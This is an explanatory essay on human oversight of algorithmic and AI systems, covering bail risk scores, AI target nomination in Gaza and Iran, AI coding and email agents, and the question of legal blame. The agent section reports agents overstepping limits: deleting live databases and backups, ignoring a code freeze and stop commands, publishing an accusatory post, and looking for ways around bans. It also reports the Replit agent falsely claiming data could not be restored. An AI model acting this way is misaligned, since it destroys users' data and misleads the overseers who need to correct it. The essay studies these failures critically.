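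In a bail decision, a judge must predict the risk of releasing a defendant and weigh it against the harm of locking up someone who has not been convicted. Governments usually assume that a risk score improves the prediction and leaves the weighing to the judge. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 participants.

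Participants who saw a score might detain more people because they thought the defendants were more dangerous, or because they had become less willing to accept the same danger. Comparing decisions with and without a score would not separate these explanations, so Green and Chen compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk. For example, they tested whether two participants who both thought a defendant had a 40% chance of reoffending or missing trial were equally likely to detain that person when only one of them had seen a score.

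In an experiment on bail decisions, participants who saw risk scores reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In an experiment on government loans for home improvements, participants who saw scores became more cautious at every level of risk, and total lending fell by 8.3%. Government Technology reports that participants did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted. Installing a prediction tool could therefore change a court's or agency's policy without anyone having decided to change it.

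The racial effect was small, and the participants were not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen argue that professionals often show the same biases, and cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in hypothetical cases. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a richer one, but the experiment could not separate a change in their estimates from a change in their values. Some judges don't follow the scores, and evaluations of real bail tools have had mixed results. One evaluation cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found no effect on incarceration.

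### Harms that an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose benefit fraud is equally common in two groups, but an authority checks 10% of the first group and 2% of the second because its model counts the first group's nationality as a risk factor. An honest person in the first group is five times as likely to be investigated, which may bring delays and demands for documents. This is unfair even if every investigation reaches the right answer.

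Checking one group more than another can also distort the evidence. If every check catches any cheating, the authority will find about ten cheats in the first group and two in the second. Someone who counts only the recorded cases, or trains a new model on them, will wrongly conclude that the first group cheats five times as much.

Removing nationality from the model might not solve this, because other data can stand in for it. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care model that used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

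Having no way to object is also a harm in itself. A claimant whom MiDAS correctly flagged for fraud still had a right to know the accusation and answer it. For those it wrongly flagged, an effective right to reply could also have prevented the penalty, because they knew which weeks they had worked, just as Richardson knew where he had been on the day of the car sale. An authority that takes people's money or arrests them before hearing from them acts without first consulting those who know the facts best.

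## What does human approval amount to when AI proposes military targets?

Someone whom an army wrongly lists as a target usually never learns of the accusation, unlike people whom police wrongly arrested after a face match, who could eventually produce an alibi. Any correction therefore has to come from those who approve the strike. Armed forces that use AI to propose targets say that a person makes the final decision, but that leaves largely unclear what the person can check before deciding.

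### From sensor data to a strike

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack a "kill chain". The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* outlines the American version, which works roughly like this when software is involved:

1. Drones, satellites and intercepted communications supply data.
2. Software or an analyst identifies something in the data. Computer vision may mark a vehicle in a video, and other programs may score people by how closely they resemble known militants.
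3. The vehicle, building or person becomes a nomination, meaning a proposed target. Software may rank the nominations by importance.
4. Software or a planner matches each target with a weapon that can hit it.
5. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists and lawyers review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. A crew launches the weapon.

A decision-support system helps with the earlier steps and leaves approval to people. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, much as the Patriot batteries could in automatic mode in 2003. In practice, the difference depends on how well people review the proposed targets. If a commander approves every target the software proposes, the software has in effect chosen them.

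### Lavender and the Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), one of the two Israeli systems that have drawn the most criticism, proposes buildings to bomb. The army confirmed in 2023 that it used the system to produce targets quickly, and said the system made recommendations to human analysts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a 2023 report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, in which a former intelligence officer called the result "a mass assassination factory".

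According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, the Lavender software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The article relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. In a passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces, one of them reports normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just long enough to make sure it was male. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. Another source, whom Common Dreams quotes, said that staff had made more checks at first, which is how complacency usually develops. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

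The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not bomb everyone on it. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these errors. If 10 of every 100 people were marked by mistake and one of those 10 was a woman, rejecting her would leave nine wrong targets among 99, lowering the error rate only from 10% to 9.1%.

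The army replied that the software's output was advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement that The Guardian published, the army also denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict over what the software did and what officers had to check, but they agree that a person formally approved each strike. Outsiders have not been able to inspect Lavender or any record of how long approvals took, so the 20 seconds and the 10% remain allegations. Having six sources makes the allegations more credible, but the sources mainly described the first weeks of the war, and practice may have changed later.

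### What can an officer check in six minutes?

An officer who approves 80 nominations in an eight-hour shift has at most six minutes for each. Losing an hour to breaks and slow-loading images would cut that to five and a quarter. Some officers may work much faster. In 2024 an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would leave 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

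The next table shows how long one officer would need to get through a list of 37,000 names at different speeds.

| Time per name | Names per eight-hour shift | Shifts needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 26 |
| 45 seconds | 640 | 58 |
| 6 minutes | 80 | 463 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 9,250 |

At two hours per name, 100 officers working every day would take about three months to review the list. An army that wants to use such a list within weeks has to hire many more reviewers, review fewer names or accept very short reviews.

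In six minutes, an officer could read a summary of the evidence, check the date of the latest image and compare the coordinates with a list of protected sites. They would not have time to order a new satellite image, watch a building long enough to learn who uses it, or find out whether a suspect's phone now belongs to someone else.

The officer also needs information from outside the system. The file the software used to nominate a target will probably support the nomination, but recent imagery, a public map or a report from someone on the ground could contradict it.

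Officers can divide their time unevenly. Spending three minutes on each of 70 routine targets would leave 27 minutes for each of the other 10. This only helps if officers have a way to identify the 10 that need closer review.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. According to a 2024 US release cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Maven helps frontline soldiers identify and strike targets and helps the chain of command approve strikes.

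Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, Maven, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. This measures only speed, and staff could make more mistakes while working faster. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software may have improved since then.

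US officials have acknowledged using Maven in real strikes. In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped find threats. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, calls this the military's first public acknowledgement of such use in individual strikes.

Maven had a larger role in the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

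### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. As of June 2026, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. By mid-October it had not published the report, although officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is publicly known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials. A UN-backed fact-finding mission did publish its conclusions, which included reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That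 finding is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The officials' accounts broadly agree on the central error: Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The school had once been inside the military compound, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

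The nomination then went through several human reviews, and confidence in the classification remained high throughout. These reviews gave much less protection than the same number of independent reviews would have. If five reviewers used separate evidence and each caught half of such errors, only about 3% of these errors would get past all five (0.5⁵). But all five may approve the wrong target if they trust the same incorrect record.

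Lack of time can't fully explain the mistake either. The school had its own website, and a satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in its courtyard. An officer with six minutes might well have found either, but only by looking beyond the military's own file. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) had proposed that targeting displays show when sensors were last updated and which information is unverified, which would at least let the person approving a target see that the data was old.

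Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, in which case staff made an error of omission by relying on warnings the software was not designed to give. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

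A better warning might not have been enough. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Central Command had also cut its civilian harm reduction team from 10 people to one, and no specialist from that team reviewed the site.

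Early coverage focused on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the school attack did not necessarily involve Claude, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. The public evidence does not show that AI picked the school. Anyone who drew up a target list from that database, with or without software, could have included the school.

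### Do these systems spare civilians?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that better information leads to better decisions. Software can combine reports that no single analyst would have read, and it could compare old and new images of every proposed target, which would take people a long time. At Minab, that comparison might have saved the school. People also make terrible targeting mistakes themselves. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 US strike that killed 10 civilians.

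Critics reply that armed forces use the time they save to attack more targets. Suppose, for illustration, that software cuts the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians from 4% to 2% but allows 300 strikes instead of 100. The number of wrongful strikes then rises from four to six. A supporter could answer that a faster campaign may end sooner, but that is a prediction about the war, and the software does not guarantee it.

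Speed is easier to defend when troops are under attack than when planners choose the date. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially in an operation launched by choice.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press, and their friend lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

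A rise in civilian deaths after the introduction of AI does not show that AI caused it, because the number and location of strikes may have changed too. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike, and in total, for similar operations with and without the software. Armed forces hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and limits that keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous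 weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

The directive also barely addresses decision support. It covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and Maven does not fire anything. If software that suggests targets is part of a weapon, the directive treats that weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons normally don't need the senior review. The directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target and does not require the operator to consult an independent source, so a 20-second approval could still count as a human selection. The laws of war still apply to the strike.

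Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that decision-support systems, like autonomous weapons, should have to meet established limits on acceptable risk. That seems reasonable, since the damage is the same when someone approves a wrong nomination without checking it as when a weapon picks the wrong target.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. It was meant to rule out having a person simply press a button when a light comes on. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the right amount of control may vary with the weapon and the situation. A system that shoots down incoming rockets, for example, has to act faster than anyone can deliberate. Critics think such flexible wording lets a military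 decide for itself that very little judgment is appropriate.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The whole system, including its people, must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts their responsibility for it. The targeting process at Minab failed the first condition, because the fact that the building was a school did not affect the decision. If staff expected Maven to perform checks it did not perform, they also lacked the understanding that the second condition requires.

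Dickerson argues in Military Times that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure, and that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. The second claim probably goes too far, because even a hurried officer may recognise the name of a hospital. But a signature on every strike is weak evidence that anyone considered refusing. Rejection rates would be a little more informative, although an officer who rejects almost nothing may be receiving excellent nominations or may have stopped reading them. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of approved targets with more time and independent evidence.

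## What went wrong when AI agents were given real accounts and systems?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files, send messages or buy things. Someone who hands a task to an agent may see only the result, whereas an officer who approves a target sees a proposal before anything happens. The agent often works with its user's permissions, so a database or mailbox accepts its commands as if the user had typed them.

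### What changes when software acts for someone

A person who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer and then decides what to do. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake and the mistakes are independent (illustrative assumptions), the chance of at least one mistake in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

An agent's later steps may build on an earlier mistake. Fortune (2026) describes research at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which found that when agents reason for too long without checking the real system, they form assumptions that no longer match it and issue commands based on them.

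Mistakes also become harder to reverse. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "action amplification" for how a small misreading can lead to changed data or altered permissions instead of a wrong sentence. Unlike a wrong sentence, which a user can ignore, a deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists.

An agent can harm people who have never used it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. It could not restore the member's place. In another case, a volunteer maintainer of a shared software project rejected a contribution because an agent had written it. The agent, built on a program called OpenClaw, looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

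### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he was already working around unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

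On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That answer is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible excuse whatever happened. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although SaaStr says the work on the app had taken nine days.

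The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

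Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's deletion of the data "unacceptable", and NDTV reports that he promised a refund and an investigation. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Those changes suggest that technical limits on the agent had been missing. It had access to live data while working on an app in development, and Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent treats such a prohibition as one request among several, not as a boundary it cannot cross.

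### Kiro and the outage in China

In December 2025 an AWS engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. The Financial Times later published an account based on four people familiar with the matter, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises. It describes roughly this sequence:

1. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions.
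2. A change of this kind normally required a second person's approval, but this one went ahead without it.
3. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran.
4. A service that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon blamed "user error", a role with misconfigured access, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

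According to both accounts, the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which supports the claim that no second person had to approve the change. A person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but the access settings explain only what Kiro was able to do. In its statement, Amazon does not explain why an agent fixing a bug would delete a live environment. It also calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length.

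Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more sharply about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". However, The Decoder also reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been a problem only inside the company.

Wang and colleagues point out that a two-person approval rule relies on the first person making a decision for the second to check. When Kiro took over the engineer's access, it also took the engineer's place in that process.

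Amazon faced similar questions after a series of outages in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one incident involved AI and that AI had not caused it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Having an engineer between the AI and the system did not stop the bad advice from being followed in that case, and human review often failed in the same way in the medical experiments.

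### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fastest of these failures happened at the company PocketOS. According to Wang and colleagues, who rely on press coverage and an incident database, a Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task on a test copy of the company's software. The agent used an access token, a digital key that lets a program give commands to an online service. The token had been issued for managing web domains, but it also let its user delete live data at Railway, the service that held the database.

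An AI agent took about nine seconds to delete a live database and every backup stored with it. It wrote afterwards that it had violated every principle it was given.

Few people watching commands scroll past could reliably notice the deletion, realise that it applied to the live database and find a way to interrupt it within nine seconds. An engineer also has little reason to watch a routine task so closely. By comparison, nine seconds is plenty of time for an attentive driver to brake, and the Tempe operator would have needed only two to four.

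The backups failed as a safeguard because the same token could delete them. Backups protect well against disk failure, but they protect against an agent only if it lacks permission to delete them.

### The inbox that kept emptying

Wang and colleagues report that a director at Meta, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), watched her OpenClaw agent start deleting messages from her Gmail inbox in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

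This is hard to blame on inattention or a lack of expertise. She sent her commands to the agent as messages, and it kept deleting. Shutting down the program worked because it did not require the agent to follow an instruction. The public account does not explain why the messages had no effect.

### How researchers classified 695 incidents

People tend to report memorable cases like these. Wang, Zhu and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for patterns in a larger collection. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents as of 17 June 2026. They selected records that involved any of 98 agent products, were tagged "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates.

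They then read the sources behind each candidate and excluded 255:

- 135 did not involve an agent as they defined it.
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm.
- 68 involved harm that did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

That left 695 incidents. To find out what the search had missed, the researchers screened a random sample of 280 of the other records, and 23 qualified. If the same share of all 2,775 other records qualifies, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing categories.

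Two researchers created the categories by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouping similar descriptions. They revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 failure modes. They also labeled each incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, or high autonomy if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched.

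Both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents and agreed well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

Of the 695 incidents, 453 were classed as low autonomy and 242 as high autonomy. An incident could involve several failure modes, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 695.

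| Failure mode | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent did more than the user had asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance: users could not tell where information came from or who had checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected: nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role: users did not know it was an AI, or in what role it acted | 88 | 63 | 25 |
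| Insufficient control: users could not easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behavioural drift: the agent gradually moved away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency: users came to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
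| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: those affected could not undo the result or put it right | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility: users could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

Agents went beyond what the user had asked for in about 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The two levels differed most in how much time people had to react. People had no real chance to stop a visible failure in 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones.

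None of these figures are failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Suppose, using invented numbers, people held a billion conversations with chatbots and gave agents 10 million longer tasks. Although the table contains more low-autonomy incidents, there would be only one per 2.2 million conversations, compared with one high-autonomy incident per 41,000 tasks.

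The databases also depend on what journalists and the public report. Wang and colleagues warn that they may contain too many severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories, and that failures companies catch internally rarely appear. The incidents span a decade and most high-autonomy cases came near the end, so some differences between the two groups may reflect newer products.

The definition of an agent was broad too. The collection includes voice assistants, companion chatbots and the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, so it provides less evidence about coding agents than readers might expect from its size.

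### What users could see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as its underlying model. In their simplest example, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If the same agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list of prices.

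The four incidents look quite different when compared this way.

| Incident | Could anyone see it in time? | Could anyone stop it? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, Lemkin found out afterwards | The freeze did not hold | Yes, he recovered the data |
| Kiro | Public accounts don't say | A required second approval might have | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours |
| Cursor | Only within about nine seconds | Probably not | The agent had also deleted the stored backups |
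| OpenClaw | Yes, the user watched it | Only from her computer | No, she lost more than 200 emails |

A more capable model might not have deleted any of this data. But users cannot predict which task a model will get wrong, while someone does decide before the work begins whether an agent can reach the backups.

The study bases its conclusion on a careful reading of cases. The researchers recommend experiments that run one model on the same task under different settings and measure the results, but they did not conduct one. All 12 failure modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. They acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different modes.

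### Approval fatigue

Making agents ask before every action may not prevent these incidents, because people who must approve a long series of mostly harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The Therac-25 operators developed the same habit with the "proceed" key.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that when people repeatedly approve an agent's actions, "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them with nurses who develop alert fatigue. He gave no figures for how quickly approvers get worse, but his claim fits the evidence on sepsis alerts and complacency.

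Amazon's guidance for AWS customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, similarly warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It adds that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, without the reasons for it or its likely consequences. This weakens Amazon's defence of Kiro, because the default it cited, in which Kiro asks before taking any action, is close to what the guidance advises against.

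Amazon also has a financial reason to criticise human review. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that the company sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them without a person approving each step. That doesn't make Brandwine wrong, but it is more revealing that Amazon added human checks after its own failures, first mandatory peer review and then, according to Wharton, extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

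Another option is to let agents work while people watch. The Next Web quotes a Google Cloud executive who says the industry's approach to cyber defence has moved from a human in the loop to AI that people oversee. This avoids the many approval requests, but the OpenClaw user lost her emails even though she was watching.

### Saving review for a few actions

People can also reserve their approval for the few actions that matter most. AWS recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar scale, with independent verification for the riskiest actions.

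Reviewing only the requests that could do serious damage gives an engineer more time for each one. In a hypothetical example, checking 300 requests a day at 10 seconds each takes 50 minutes. If only five of those requests could do serious damage, the engineer could spend 10 minutes on each of the five instead.

Replit's agent, Kiro, the Cursor agent and the OpenClaw agent all deleted something, so requiring a person to approve every deletion beforehand would have covered all four cases. The OpenClaw user might then have had to approve hundreds of email deletions one by one, unless the software grouped them into a single request. Limiting agents' permissions and making their actions reversible would reduce the need for such requests.

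Selective review works only if something reliably identifies the dangerous actions. At PocketOS, a rule based on the token's stated purpose would have treated the agent's work as domain management. AWS advises using fixed rules to classify actions, because hostile text could cause a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. Agents can also get around a rule without an attacker's involvement. According to Brandwine, an agent that learns it is not allowed to delete a database may look for another way to reach the same result.

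Some dangerous work also looks routine. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent on the app-building platform Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The agent had not deleted anything or sent any messages, and someone would have had to test the check or read the code closely to catch the mistake.

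## Who is held responsible, and what does the law ask of the human?

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error", and companies often blame the person closest to the machine when an automated system fails. Courts and the public sometimes agree, but less consistently than the best-known theory on the subject might suggest.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though that part protects the people inside.

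One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

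Certification can have a similar effect. According to Elish, an aircraft's autopilot officially counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as on Air France 447, the failure is treated under the rules as the pilot's alone.

Elish also gives a counterexample. After the Therac-25 overdoses, press reports blamed the computer rather than the operators. She suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault. But the newspaper story she quotes appeared in June 1986, about a year after that overdose. Her other explanations are more convincing: the machine plainly failed to do what its designers intended, and the operator had no way to know.

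Elish wrote about how Americans perceive blame and left legal liability aside, but she thought these perceptions could influence formal decisions. Two court cases over car crashes, one criminal and one civil, allow a rough test of that idea.

### The Uber prosecution

Days after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the city's police chief said the company would probably not be at fault, but he did not rule out charges against the operator. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without explaining the decision in detail. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

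Vasquez said she had been checking work messages, but the police and the NTSB concluded that she had been watching television. Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this dispute misses the point, which is why she felt safe looking away. He thinks she had learned to feel safe over dozens of uneventful trips. He argues that prosecutors should not have charged her, because some normal drivers would also have hit the pedestrian. He also objects to the NTSB naming her as the probable cause. He says safety agencies tend to use that phrase for the last event before a crash, but the public understands it as assigning blame.

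Green would look instead at who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. That test counts heavily against Uber, which had months to add safeguards and had removed the second crew member. But Green also uses it to conclude that the pedestrian was probably the main cause, because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic. Someone can have had the best opportunity to avoid an accident without deserving punishment for it.

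The term "moral crumple zone" partly fits this case. The NTSB had found serious failings at Uber, yet only the person in the driver's seat was prosecuted over the death. But she had more control than the term implies, and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. It is reasonable to think that she deserved some of the blame and that the company faced too few consequences.

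### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians. Tesla blamed McGee entirely, saying his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system.

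In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the sums:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, so the jury put the total loss at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

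The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver mainly responsible.
- A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry.
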